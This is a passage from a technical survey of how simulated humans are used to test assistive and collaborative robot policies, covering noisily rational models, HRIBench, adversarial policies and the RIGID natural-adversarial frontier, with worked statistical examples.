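A script fixes what the person does, whereas a noisily rational model starts from what the person wants. Each action $a$ in state $s$ has a value $Q(s,a)$, which is higher the better it serves the person's goal. The simulated person chooses among the actions with the softmax formula:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

The number $\beta$ sets how rational the person is. At zero, all actions are equally likely, and at high values the person nearly always picks the best one.

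Suppose a person wants a cup on the far side of the robot arm. Reaching across the arm takes 4 seconds and walking round it takes 6, so the values are −4 and −6. With $\beta = 1$, the person reaches across with probability $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 88%. With $\beta = 0.5$ the probability is 73%, and with $\beta = 3$ it is 99.8%. The simulated person also reacts to the robot. If the arm swings out so that reaching across would take 8 seconds, the probability at $\beta = 1$ falls to 12%.

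Simulating this kind of person can reveal whether a robot misreads someone who hesitates or takes a longer route. The tester can let the search vary $\beta$, much as Bhatt and colleagues did with their simulated worker.

Noisily rational people rarely make a serious mistake, and they don't make the same one consistently. If putting a hand into the closing gripper is worth 10 less than the alternative, a person with $\beta = 1$ does it about once in 22,000 choices. Someone who believes the robot is switched off might do it every time. Lowering $\beta$ makes the mistake more common, but it also makes all the person's other choices more erratic.

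The result also depends on how the programmer lists the options. If the list contains three equally long routes round the arm instead of one, the chance of reaching across falls from 88% to 71%, although the person's preferences are the same.

### Partners trained with the robot and partners copied from people

A simulated human can also be trained together with the robot, with both earning the same reward. The two may learn to work very well together by developing habits that suit only each other. For example, the human might always turn the forearm to the left, and the robot might come to depend on it. Testing the robot with this partner can show that the task is possible, but it doesn't reveal the robot's dependence on the habit. Pairing the robot with a simulated human from a separate training run is an easy way to look for this problem.

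In *Moving Out*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) note that agents trained only with each other often struggle to adapt to people, especially in physical tasks, where a small difference in angle or force can change the outcome. Carroll and colleagues reported in 2019 that agents trained with models of human behaviour worked better with imperfect human partners than agents trained only with each other did (cited in Shaji, Hassan and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Generative Models as Interactive Emergent Representations of Human-Like Collaborative Behavior*).

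Behaviour cloning models people by training a network to predict what recorded people did next. Kang and colleagues use it to imitate unfamiliar people in repeatable tests. In their simulated game, two players move objects of different shapes and weights through narrow passages. The team recorded over 1,000 pairs of demonstrations from 36 people, divided the people into two groups and trained separate agents on each group's demonstrations. Pairing agents from different groups tests each one with a partner that behaves like people absent from its training data, so the team doesn't have to recruit new volunteers for every test.

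This can reveal whether a robot has adapted too closely to the people in its training data, but not how it would cope with people unlike any of the 36, such as somebody with muscle spasms. People simulated by behaviour cloning also have the same compounding errors as robots trained that way. In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) trained three networks to imitate drivers on German motorways. The simplest had a crash rate of 63%, so a self-driving car tested among such drivers would have many accidents that are poor evidence about real traffic.

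### Generated people and HRIBench

Generative models can produce behaviour that nobody recorded. Shaji and colleagues had language models play a colour-matching game with people. The models act by calling functions such as moving, picking up an object or speaking. They can propose plans and ask for clarification, so they could test how a robot handles a misunderstanding. They are a poor test of whether a gripper stops in time, because they choose whole actions instead of controlling a hand, and participants wanted them to respond faster.

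Motion generators fill this gap by turning a description into body movements. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use one in *HRIBench*, a set of 13 simulated tasks in which a robot arm works with or around a person. The person has one of three roles. An Instructor shows the robot what to do with a gesture or demonstration, a Collaborator works with it, for example by handing over an object, and an Intruder disrupts its work.

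A language model first writes a script for each interaction. Each step of the script specifies the person's role, the goal, the timing, the range of human movements and the conditions for success. The motion generator then produces a moving skeleton, and the program adjusts the hands, torso and direction of approach to fit the script. The team made many versions of each task with the same purpose by varying the person's timing and movements, the positions of objects and the moments of interruption.

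The team ran every version in the simulator and rejected those with unreachable states, bodies passing through objects or gestures that missed their target. People then checked the rest, and 786 of the 2,000 versions remained. For each task, the team used 50 of these to train the policies further and kept 10 for testing. The table shows how often each policy succeeded.

| Role of the person | GR00T N1.5 | π0.5 | ACT |
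|---|---|---|---|
| Instructor | 53.3% | 53.3% | 43.3% |
| Collaborator | 50.0% | 45.7% | 37.1% |
| Intruder | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

The policies often continued with their original plan after the Intruder disrupted it. They always followed the required order of steps, but this was not enough to complete the task. The percentages are consistent with three Intruder tasks of ten runs each, so each policy probably succeeded in three of 30 runs. With so few runs, a policy's true success rate could be from about 2% to 27%. The large drop from the other two roles is convincing, but the three equal scores don't show that the policies cope equally well with intruders.

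Liu and colleagues also trained GR00T N1.5 for a small physical arm, using 20 real demonstrations for each of three tasks. It succeeded in 3 of 30 trials. When they trained it on simulated interactions before the real demonstrations, it succeeded in 13, including 4 of the 10 trials in which a person interfered. A difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Some of the gain may come from extra training on the task, since the comparison did not include simulated training without a person.

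The simulator approximates contact from hand and object positions instead of modelling it in detail. The team warns against treating the benchmark as a real-world safety evaluation.

### People who try to make the robot fail

The freest simulated human has no goal except to make the robot fail, like the adversary that toppled the walking robot.

In *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021), Huck, Ledermann and Kröger put an adversarial virtual worker into six simulated factory workplaces. At each step, the worker combines one of six walking motions with one of six postures. An attempt lasts eight steps of 0.2 seconds, which allows $36^8$, or nearly three trillion, sequences. The program checks at each step whether an arm could reach the robot, including around a barrier, instead of having the search control the arms directly. An attempt succeeds if the worker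 can touch the robot while it is moving fast enough to exceed the force limit for the part of the body it would hit.

Huck and colleagues built one safety flaw into each workplace, so they knew what the search should find. They ran each search method ten times per workplace, with up to 320 attempts per run. Monte Carlo tree search missed the flaw in one of its 60 runs, and random movement missed it in seven. Two equally good methods would differ by at least this much by chance about 6% of the time. The flaws were also fairly easy to find, since random movement found them in 53 runs, so the comparison gives little evidence about rarer hazards. The team has a person replay each failure and decide whether it could happen in a real workplace.

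An adversary that learns can find much stranger behaviour. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Adversarial Policies* with two simulated humanoid robots, a runner that tries to cross a line and an opponent that tries to stop it. The runner had learned by playing against earlier versions of its opponent for at least 680 million time steps. The team then froze the runner's policy and trained a new opponent for 20 million steps, rewarding it only for the result of each game.

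The new opponent fell to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched. This opponent won 86% of games, while a normal opponent that tried to block the runner won 47%.

To find out why, the team replaced the runner's view of its opponent with a fixed, typical starting position. The blinded runner beat the strange opponent in 99% of games, but its losses to the normal opponent rose from 47% to 78%. The strange opponent was therefore winning by affecting what the runner observed, not by getting in its way. Unfamiliarity alone does not explain the result, because opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games.

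The attack worked better against some policies than others. In a sumo game, where falling over means losing, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One policy fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other policies, the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, fewer than ordinary opponents did.

Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%, but the runner could no longer play well against the normal opponent. Retraining against both opponents mostly avoided this. New adversaries still beat both retrained runners at least as often as the first adversary had beaten the original runner, this time by lying on the ground and tripping them.

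Gleave and colleagues call the runner's observations "natural" because they result from physical movement and not from altered sensor readings. This standard is much weaker than resemblance to human behaviour. Their results show that a policy can fail against an opponent that plays badly by any ordinary measure, but not that a person would ever lie down in the same situation. RIGID, the method of He and colleagues, therefore also rewards its adversaries for moving naturally.

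### When the person and the robot share a goal

In the running game, a good policy could run past an opponent on the ground, so losing to such an opponent exposes a weakness. In a cooperative task, failure may not reveal a weakness in the robot's policy, because a partner can make any robot fail. For example, no robot can hand a cup to a person who keeps both hands behind their back. Gleave and colleagues chose competitive games partly for this reason, noting that even the best possible policy may be exploitable in a collaborative task such as driving.

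A tester can allow for this by measuring how much of the failure a better robot could have avoided:

$$L(h) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi', h) - J(\pi, h)$$

Here $J(\pi, h)$ is the success rate of the tested policy $\pi$ with human behaviour $h$, and the maximum is over all possible policies. If the person refuses the cup, both terms are zero and so is the loss. If the person holds out a hand slightly lower than usual, the best policy might succeed 95% of the time and the tested one 30%, which gives a loss of 65 percentage points. Nobody knows the true maximum, but the tester can train another policy with that person. The avoidable loss is then at least the difference between the two success rates.

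If a person doesn't cooperate, a robot can be excused for failing to deliver the cup, but not for hitting the person. Huck and colleagues point out that safety standards for industrial robots explicitly require hazard analyses to cover workers' mistakes. An uncooperative simulated human is therefore a fairer test of safety than of helpfulness, provided that a careful robot could have avoided the injury.

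### Disturbances fixed in advance and disturbances found by search

HRIBench's intruders are difficult, but they don't target any particular robot. Liu and colleagues generate the interruptions independently of the policies and test every policy on the same ones, which makes the comparison fair.

However, fixed disturbances can easily miss a weakness. Suppose a policy mishandles 5% of possible interruptions. Thirty interruptions drawn at random would include none of these about 21% of the time ($0.95^{30}$). An adversary could search for the interruptions that the policy mishandles, and might learn to grab the cup just as the gripper begins to close.

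Results from such searches are harder to compare. If one search makes policy A fail in 80% of runs and another makes policy B fail in 60%, A may be less robust, or the search against it may have gone better. A reasonable compromise is to search equally hard against each policy, pool the disturbances found and run every policy on the whole pool. This works best when the policies share weaknesses, as they did in the running game, where the adversaries trained against the retrained runners also beat the original. A policy added later would have an unfair advantage until the tester had also searched for its weaknesses.

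### Realistic partners and useful partners

Developers also use simulated humans to train robots, and the most realistic ones seem a natural choice for both training and testing. Jiang and colleagues tested whether realistic partners train better robots. They built eight models of motorway drivers and six of a person handing over an object, most of them fitted to recordings. They trained three separate policies with each model, then tested every policy with all the models for the same task. For these tests, they refitted the models to recordings they had set aside.

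The team rated each model with standard measures of realism and variety. For each measure, they compared the policy trained with the top-rated model with the best and worst policies:

$$\text{regret} = \frac{R_{\text{best}} - R_{\text{chosen}}}{R_{\text{best}} - R_{\text{worst}}}$$

If the policies earned average rewards of 20, 26 and 30, and a measure selected the partner that produced the 26, the measure's regret would be 0.4. Regret is 0 when the measure selects the most useful partner and 1 when it selects the least useful.

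No measure worked reliably. One compared how quantities such as speed and acceleration were distributed in the recordings and in the simulation. Averaged over these quantities, its regret was 0.00 for driving but 1.00 for handovers. The Fréchet distance, a widely used measure of how similar two sets of data are, had a regret of 1.00 for handovers in all 14 settings the team tried. Both measures seem to have given better scores to a model that generates convincingly human variations on recorded hand movements.

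The driving models show that a realism score can be misleading. In the table, lower divergence means a closer match to recorded speeds, accelerations, gaps between cars and relative speeds.

| Driving model | Divergence from recordings | Crash rate | Rate of leaving the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gipps (fixed rules) | 0.23 | 0% | 0% |
| Krauß (fixed rules) | 0.29 | 0% | 0% |
| IDM (fixed rules) | 0.31 | 0.06% | 0% |
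| Simple imitation network | 0.03 | 63% | 75% |
| Imitation network with random choices | 0.10 | 49% | 41% |
| Imitation network with attention | 0.15 | 45% | 5% |
| Random acceleration | 0.05 | 91% | 52% |
| Random acceleration, wider sideways range | 0.06 | 98% | 87% |

By this measure, drivers who accelerate at random are more realistic than rule-based drivers, which almost never crash. One likely reason is that the measure scores each quantity separately and ignores timing. A driver who brakes as often as people do, but at the wrong moments, can still get an excellent score.

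Training among drivers controlled by the simple imitation network nevertheless produced the best driving policy, or one very close to it. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the network's bad driving worked like adversarial training by exposing the policy to difficult situations. Difficulty alone was not enough, since policies trained among the random drivers did poorly.

The scoring may have favoured this result, because five of the eight driving models used in the tests were of the crash-prone kinds, which gave policies trained in erratic traffic an advantage. But when the team tested policies only among the rule-based IDM drivers, five policies trained with other models earned a higher average reward than the one trained with IDM, which earned 26.9. That is stronger evidence that the best training partner need not resemble the people the robot will meet. The study included no tests with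 real people, and its handover task reduced each hand to a single point.

For training, an unrealistic partner is acceptable if the resulting policy works well with people, just as unrealistic objects helped Ren and Majumdar's grasping policy. The same partner can be useless in a test. If a car crashes among random drivers, the developer learns little about how it would cope with human ones and can't use the failure rate to estimate the rate on real roads. Testers need partners that behave like people in the respects that matter for the failure, including when they act and how they respond to the robot. Before relying on a measure of naturalness, testers can check that it doesn't rate obviously wrong behaviour, such as random driving, as more natural than careful driving.

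## Measuring the trade-off between natural and adversarial human motion

He and colleagues use RIGID to train dozens of adversaries against the same robot, varying the limit on how unnaturally the simulated person may move. Some adversaries may move in any way, while others must stay very close to a reference human. The results trace out the natural-adversarial frontier, the set of behaviours for which no other behaviour is both more natural and more damaging. They introduced the frontier at the Conference on Robot Learning in November 2023 as a measure of how robust an assistive robot is.

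Two examples on He and colleagues' project page show why they look for more than worst-case failures. In the itch-scratching task, an unconstrained adversary learns to hide its arm where the robot cannot reach it. The researchers consider this failure acceptable because ordinary users are unlikely to do this and safety measures could deal with it. When the adversary is also rewarded for moving naturally, it finds that a small jerk of the arm, which a user could easily make by accident, sends the robot spinning wildly.

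### Turning a limit into a price

Let $\pi_R$ be the robot policy under test, $\pi_H$ the reference human and $\pi'_H$ the adversary. The person and the robot share a reward, and $R(\pi_R, \pi'_H)$ is its expected total over a run. For a fixed limit $\delta$, the search would be

$$\min_{\pi'_H} R(\pi_R, \pi'_H) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_f(\pi'_H \,\|\, \pi_H) \le \delta$$

Here $D_f$ is a divergence, a number that is zero when the adversary moves exactly like the reference human and grows as their movements differ more.

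Reinforcement learning needs a reward to maximise, and a limit does not provide one. RIGID therefore replaces the limit with a price $\lambda$ on each unit of divergence, a standard technique called a Lagrange multiplier:

$$\max_{\pi'_H} \big[ -R(\pi_R, \pi'_H) - \lambda D_f(\pi'_H \,\|\, \pi_H) + \lambda\delta \big]$$

The last term is the same for every adversary, so the program can drop it without changing which adversary scores highest. This leaves a reward for damage minus a penalty for unnatural movement.

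Suppose each motion's score is its damage minus $\lambda$ times its divergence. Sitting as usual has a damage of 0.1 and no divergence, stretching an arm has a damage of 0.6 and a divergence of 0.3, and flinging an elbow has a damage of 0.9 and a divergence of 0.8. At $\lambda = 0$, flinging an elbow scores highest. At $\lambda = 1$, the scores are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, so stretching an arm scores highest. At $\lambda = 3$, stretching an arm falls to −0.3 and sitting as usual scores highest.

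For any penalty weight on divergence, the highest-scoring behaviour is also the most damaging one within some limit on divergence. If another behaviour did more damage without diverging more, it would have scored higher. The reverse does not hold, because some behaviours on the frontier don't score highest at any weight, as in the earlier example with scenarios A, B and C.

When $\lambda$ is zero, the adversary receives the negative of the robot's reward. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, only divergence matters, and the adversary comes to move like the reference human, whom the robot nearly always helps successfully. He and colleagues recommend trying both extremes first on any new task. If the first run fails to produce a damaging adversary, or the second fails to produce a natural one, the training isn't working and results for values in between would mean little.

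### Estimating divergence with a discriminator

The reference human and the adversary are both neural networks, and no practical formula gives the divergence between the movements they produce. RIGID estimates it from recorded runs. The reference data are 40 runs of the simulated human with the robot, or ten minutes in total. A second network, the discriminator $D$, learns to give 1 to the adversary's behaviour and −1 to the reference behaviour by minimising

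$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{adversary}}\big[(D-1)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{reference}}\big[(D+1)^2\big]$$

If a given behaviour has probability $q$ under the adversary and $p$ under the reference human, the best possible score for it is

$$D^* = \frac{q-p}{q+p}$$

A posture that is equally common in both scores 0. One that is three times as common in the adversary's runs scores 0.5, and one that never occurs in the reference scores 1. Averaging $D^2$ over each set of runs and adding the two averages gives

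$$\int \frac{(q-p)^2}{q+p}$$

which is a form of the $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) divergence. It is 0 when the two sets match and 2 when they have nothing in common. The adversary pays a penalty only for its own runs, since it cannot change the reference. The formula also assumes a perfect discriminator, which a network trained on ten minutes of data can only approximate.

Training alternates between one update of the adversary and one small update of the discriminator. If the discriminator stayed fixed, the adversary could find strange movements that fool it and keep using them. With regular updates, the discriminator learns to recognise those movements.

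A discriminator that learns too quickly causes the opposite problem. Once it perfectly separates the reference runs from the adversary's runs, nearly every movement the adversary tries gets the same penalty, so the adversary gets no indication of how to move more naturally. The team therefore adds noise to the joint readings, starting at ten times each joint's usual variation, and gradually reduces it. They also give errors on the reference runs four times as much weight as errors on the adversary's runs.

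### Choosing the prices and drawing the curve

In the itch-scratching task, $\lambda$ runs from 0.00001 to 10. The program spaces the values evenly on a logarithmic scale, because linear spacing would put almost all the adversaries at the strict end. With six values, the first round uses about 0.00001, 0.00016, 0.0025, 0.04, 0.63 and 10.

As the penalty on unnatural motion rises, the adversary usually switches at some point to a different kind of movement, and its naturalness jumps. Suppose the six adversaries, in order of increasing penalty, have naturalness scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.62, 0.80 and 0.95. The largest jump, from 0.10 to 0.62, is between penalties of 0.0025 and 0.04, so the program spaces the next six penalties across that interval. Because training is noisy, it looks for the jump by comparing the lowest of several scores on one side with the highest of several on the other.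 The team ran three rounds of six penalties for each of three random seeds, which produced the 54 adversaries mentioned earlier.

This refinement may not always fill the gap. If the missing behaviours are not optimal at any penalty weight, further rounds only locate the weight at which the jump happens more precisely. In practice, training often stops before reaching the best adversary for a given weight, so some runs may still produce behaviours in the gap.

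The horizontal axis of the graph shows naturalness, the share of the adversary's behaviour that the discriminator attributes to the reference human ($D$ below 0). This standard is lenient because the reference runs are given four times the weight. An ideal discriminator would output $(q-4p)/(q+4p)$, where $q$ and $p$ are how common a movement is in the adversary's runs and the reference runs, so a movement counts as natural unless it is more than four times as common in the adversary's runs. A naturalness of 0.6 therefore means that 60% of the adversary's behaviour meets this standard, not that a behaviour has a 60% probability or that 60% of people would show it.

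The vertical axis shows adversarialness, the negative of the robot's reward on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$A = \frac{-R - 200}{1200}$$

The team set the ends of the adversarialness scale by trying normal and harmful movements in virtual reality. A reward of −800 scores 0.5. The program clips rewards outside the range, so −1,400 and −2,500 both score 1, and the graph does not show that the second is much worse.

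The program draws the frontier by connecting the outermost points. The area under this curve summarises it in one number, and a smaller area generally means a more robust robot. An ideal robot's curve drops sharply at the left edge, since only very unnatural movements make it fail. The curves of the robots the team tested stayed high further to the right. Many adversaries with a naturalness between 0.4 and 0.8 still caused failures, and in some of the failures RIGID found, the robot hit the person's head.

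### Comparing the frontier with real people

He and colleagues claim that the curve is exhaustive, meaning that no failure lies above it, and faithful, meaning that its measure of naturalness matches people's judgments. They tested both claims with two robot policies that had the same standard training and differed only in their random seeds.

To test how exhaustive RIGID's search was, eight people with no experience of the robot played the seated person in virtual reality. An expert, the author whose extended arm set one robot spinning, then tried to make the robots collide with the person. All of their behaviours fell below the frontiers, meaning that RIGID had found more damaging behaviour at the same level of naturalness.

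This is weak evidence about ordinary users. The team showed the eight novices three runs of the simulated human and then asked them to perform similar movements in their own way, so they had little reason to depart from what they had seen. Even if they had acted freely, finding no counterexample among eight people would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with up to 31% of such users producing one ($1 - 0.05^{1/8}$).

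The expert was trying to cause failures, so it is more informative that they did not beat the frontier. But the project page describes the failures they produced as exaggerated and unnatural. Such behaviour belongs on the left of the graph, where the adversary may do almost anything and is hard to beat. It tells us less about the middle, where the frontier is supposed to be most useful.

The paper's own appendix gives the best reason to doubt that the curve is exhaustive. The team repeated the search with a different measure of divergence, maximum mean discrepancy, which needs no discriminator. It converts each run to a long list of features and compares the averages for the two sets:

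$$\text{MMD}^2 = \lVert \mu_{\text{adversary}} - \mu_{\text{reference}} \rVert^2$$

This version did worse in some cases but found failures that the first search had missed. He and colleagues suggest combining several measures. They acknowledge that RIGID only approximates the true frontier and that more runs would reduce the error.

Every point on the graph is a behaviour that some adversary produced, so apart from noise in the scores, a better search can raise the curve but not lower it. The true area is therefore probably larger than the measured one, and a robot may get a small measured area only because its weaknesses are hard to find.

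The paper also reports evidence that the frontier predicts how robots will perform in deployment. Of the two robots, the first had the larger area, and the expert found it easier to break. But a random ordering of two robots would be right half the time, and neither robot worked with a physical person.

### What the raters judged

To test faithfulness, the team showed 15 novices a run of the reference human and asked which of two behaviours resembled it more. One came from RIGID and the other from a user in virtual reality. The raters found no large difference between them, as expected from their similar naturalness scores.

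In two smaller studies, five novices each rated 30 pairs of runs on scales from 0 to 7. In one study, the runs in each pair had similar naturalness but differed in adversarialness by more than 0.3, and the raters generally considered the run with the higher adversarialness more dangerous. In the other, the runs were about equally damaging but differed in naturalness, and the raters generally found that the run with the higher naturalness score looked more like the reference.

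The three studies support the ordering on both axes, but the raters judged how closely each behaviour resembled the simulated human, so their answers do not show whether a real person with an itch would move like that. In the study with 15 raters, they also saw only a still image from each of the two runs, so they could not see whether the arm had jerked suddenly into a contorted posture.

### Four ways to train the robot

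He et al. then used the area to compare four training methods. Standard training combined reinforcement learning with imitation of the robot originally trained alongside the simulated human. Population-based training, which they took from Czempin and Gleave, used three simulated humans from different random seeds.

The third method, PALM, comes from *Learning Representations that Enable Generalization in Assistive Tasks* (He, Erickson and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. PALM is meant to help robots work with people who behave differently from those in training. It trains with a wide range of simulated people and learns to summarise the current person's recent behaviour in a few numbers, which the robot uses to adapt.

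For the fourth method, the team computed the frontier of a standard policy and picked the most damaging adversaries with a naturalness between 0.2 and 0.8. They then trained the policy further, using these adversaries in 15% of runs and the original simulated human in the rest. The table shows the area and the robot's success rate for each method.

| Training method | Area under the frontier (lower is better) | Success rate |
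|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.630 | 1.0 |
| Population-based training | 0.584 | 0.83 |
| PALM | 0.668 | 0.95 |
| Retraining on RIGID's failures | 0.473 | 1.0 |

According to the paper's text, the existing robustness methods improve on standard training, but in the table only population-based training does. It reduced the area by 7%, but the robot failed in 17% of runs. PALM's area is about 6% larger than standard training's. This comparison may be unfair to PALM, because its training included itches anywhere on both arms, while the basic task has only two possible locations.

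Retraining on RIGID's failures reduced the area by a quarter and kept the success rate at 100%. RIGID trains new adversaries for each robot, so the new area doesn't only measure performance on failures the robot had practised. But these adversaries are trained with the same kind of discriminator and the same reward for damage as those used in retraining, which gave the retrained policy preparation that the other methods lacked. He and colleagues call this policy an "oracle", which suggests that they don't regard it as an equal competitor.

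The result shows that a better policy can handle many of the failures RIGID found, so at least some of them were avoidable. That doesn't establish that the robot copes better with people. A simple check would be to have the expert try to break the retrained robot in virtual reality, but the published sessions used only the two standard policies.

### A reference that is itself simulated

The standard of naturalness is a simulated human that learned to move by training together with a robot. Repeating that training with other random seeds produced simulated humans that moved differently, though all within a reasonable range. A movement could therefore count as natural when compared with one simulated human and unnatural when compared with another, even though neither simulated human moves more like a real person than the other.

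He and colleagues recommend using recordings of real people instead. They also argue that many assistive tasks have a standard way of interacting. To be dressed, for example, a person has to extend an arm. This defence is reasonable for tasks that leave people little choice, but it is less convincing for users who cannot make the standard movement, including many people who need help with dressing.

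The discriminator also has no memory. It scores each moment separately, so a run would get the same average score if its moments were reordered. A person who reaches towards the robot and pulls back ten times in a row may still score as natural, provided each posture is familiar. The jerk on the project page raises the same problem, because a sudden movement can pass through ordinary postures. The authors reply that their adversaries mostly exploit unusual states rather than unusual timing. They expect a discriminator with memory to reveal subtler failures, but also to make training harder.

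The discriminator's inputs may also be a problem. The paper's advice for new tasks lists robot poses, velocities and contact forces as the features that define naturalness in the itch-scratching task. But the robot nearly always succeeds in the reference runs. If a slight movement by the person sends the robot spinning, its pose will look nothing like the reference poses. The run will then get a low naturalness score even though the person did nothing unusual, and the graph would make the most worrying failures look less natural than they are. A discriminator that observed only the person would avoid this.

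### Random variation and crossing curves

The frontier also depends on random seeds. Reinforcement learning can produce a strong adversary with one seed and a weak one with another, so the team searched with three. The two robots in the user study also had different frontier areas, although their training differed only in the seed.

The table gives one area per method and does not show this variation, so it is hard to tell whether variation alone explains the gaps of about 0.04 between standard training and the two existing methods. The drop of 0.157 from retraining is more convincing, but it also needs to be checked against this variation. Training five robots with each method to check these differences would require 20 frontiers. At 648 core-hours each, they would take 12,960 core-hours, or a little over five days on 100 cores.

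Even exact areas can rank two robots misleadingly if their curves cross. Suppose RIGID finds these levels of adversarialness for two robots:

| Naturalness of the movement | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.35 |

With straight lines between the points, the area is 0.475 for robot A and 0.45 for robot B, so B appears slightly more robust. But B does worse than A with every movement in the more natural half of the graph. Its total area is smaller only because it copes better with contortions, which count as much towards the area as ordinary movements do. If the tester measured only the area above a naturalness of 0.5, the areas would be 0.125 for A and 0.20 for B, and the ranking would reverse.

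This seems to have happened in the study. He et al. report that population-based training improved the area but made the robot worse at helping the more natural simulated humans. A hospital choosing by area alone would pick the robot trained this way, even though it fails more often with typical patients.

The paper warns that a robot with a small area may still have a few dangerous weaknesses, and that testers need to look at the whole curve. The project page states that the smaller the area, the safer the robot is "against all naturally adversarial scenarios", but this is true only if one robot's curve lies below the other's everywhere.

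### Realistic people, rational people and averages

Later work has addressed several of these problems separately. *Learning Robot Policies for Whole-Body Mobility Assistance via Dynamic Human Motion Generation* (Ban, Nagai and colleagues, 2026) simulates a person whom a robot helps out of a chair or lifts and carries. Its discriminator learns from motion-capture recordings of six people and compares each posture with the next, so it can detect a sudden jerk. A failing robot does not directly make the person look unnatural, because the discriminator receives data only about the person.

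It still cannot detect a strange pattern that develops over several seconds. Twelve recordings of 10 to 20 seconds per task also cover only a small part of how people move. Ban and colleagues also use the simulated person to train robots, so they reward it for cooperating. A tester could replace that reward with RIGID's reward for damage. The result would need careful checking, because the team designed the simulated person to respond to helpful robots and not to recover from unfamiliar robot behaviour.

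Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, restrict the adversary without any reference recordings. They require it to be rational, which means that its behaviour must be the best possible response to at least one partner:

$$\min_h J(\pi, h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h \in \text{BR}(\pi') \ \text{for some } \pi'$$

Here $J(\pi, h)$ is how well the tested policy $\pi$ does with behaviour $h$, and $\text{BR}(\pi')$ is the set of behaviours that work best with partner $\pi'$. A person who hides the itching arm fails this test, because no robot could do well with them. Someone who always turns their forearm to the left may pass, since that could be ideal with a robot that approaches from that side.

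To enforce the rule, the program never rewards the adversary for doing damage. The adversary learns only to work well with a third player, the manipulator. The manipulator earns reward when the habits the adversary picks up from it clash with those of the tested policy.

In a simulated kitchen game, this method exposed a weakness in a policy that scored 240 when playing with a copy of itself. The policy had learned to expect both cooks to move clockwise around the kitchen. When the adversary moved anticlockwise, which is equally sensible, the score fell to 4.6. Lauffer and colleagues tested the method only in games. Its requirement that the adversary's behaviour be the best response to some partner is more useful for finding clashes between reasonable habits, and would exclude some failures that matter for assistive robots. A muscle spasm is not the best response to any partner, but a robot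 that helps people with spasms has to cope with it.

Another obstacle is the computation needed to train so many adversaries. For traffic, Nie and colleagues reduce it by averaging two trained networks. The RIGID paper proposes reducing it by training one base adversary and adapting it to each setting of the trade-off. Averaging may not work for human movement, because one adversary may hide its arm and another may jerk it, and a network halfway between them might do neither well.

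In *Assistax*, Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues (2025) measure robustness with a varied set of simulated people instead of searching for failures. Their benchmark includes scratching, feeding, tooth brushing, washing and lifting an arm. For each task they trained 630 simulated people, who differ in their habits, in how they want the robot to touch them, and in disabilities such as tremors, weak joints or a limited range of movement. The robot trains with some of these people, and its robustness score is its average reward with people it did not train with.

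A robot's average reward can hide a serious failure. If a robot earns a reward of 100 with each of 99 people and −500 with the last one because it hits that person, its average is still 94. RIGID searches for people like the last one, but its frontier doesn't show how often the robot will meet them.

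## From the failures found to a measure of robustness

A developer can't judge how robust a robot is just by finding a simulated person it hits. Researchers usually report robustness as one of four numbers. Only the failure probability describes how the robot will perform in use, and the other three also depend on how hard the tester searched for failures.

| Reported number | What it measures | What changes it besides the policy |
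|---|---|---|
| Worst case found | Damage in the single worst run | Number of runs, quality of the search |
| Attack success rate | Share of generated runs, or of starting scenes, in which the search causes the failure | Attempts per scene, limits on realism |
| Number and spread of failures | How many different failures the search finds, and over what range of scenarios | Number of runs, choice of features |
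| Failure probability | Share of runs in use that fail | Errors in the estimate of how common each scenario is |

The worst case found can only get worse as a search continues. If damage scores follow a normal distribution, the worst of 100 random runs is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the worst of 10,000 is 3.9. The same robot therefore looks less robust when it is tested with more runs. The QD-score and the area under the natural-adversarial frontier also tend to grow with the number of runs.

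An attack success rate depends on how many attempts count as one attack. Suppose an adversary causes a collision in 1% of its attempts. If the tester allows ten attempts per scene and counts the scene as a failure when any of them succeeds, the rate is 9.6%. With 100 attempts per scene, the same policy and adversary produce a rate of 63%.

### When a search finds nothing

Corso and colleagues write that testers commonly deem a system safe if they have found no failure after adequately exploring the possible disturbances. It is hard to know what counts as adequate exploration.

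In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) showed that a weak search for failures can be badly misleading. They trained policies to keep a simulated humanoid standing from randomly chosen starting postures. Of five policies, the median one fell about once in 110,000 runs. A tester who drew postures at random would need more than 300,000 runs, more than training took, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall. A tester with a smaller budget would probably conclude that the humanoid never falls.

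This policy produced almost no failures to learn from, so the team used records from earlier in training, when the humanoid fell much more often. They trained a network to predict the chance of a fall from the starting posture and the stage of training. To test the final policy, the program draws a batch of ordinary postures, runs the one with the highest predicted risk and repeats this until the humanoid falls. The median search took 33 runs. In a simulated driving task, where failure meant hitting a wall, finding a failure took 5 runs instead of 1,000.

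The network's risk estimates can be wrong as long as they rank the postures correctly. Suppose it predicts a 20% chance of falling from a twisted posture and 2% from an upright one, when the final policy's real risks are 0.02% and 0.002%. Both predictions are a thousand times too high, but the program still picks the twisted posture. The method fails if the final policy has weaknesses that the earlier versions did not have.

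### Correcting for a directed search

A directed search finds failures quickly because it over-represents dangerous scenarios. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each run, as the full cross-entropy method does. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of scenario $x$ in use, $q(x)$ its probability in the test, and $F(x)$ the chance that the policy fails in it. Multiplying and dividing by $q(x)$ leaves the failure probability unchanged:

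$$P_{\text{fail}} = \sum_x p(x)\,F(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,F(x)$$

The right-hand side is an average over scenarios drawn from the test distribution $q$. A tester can therefore estimate it from $n$ test runs:

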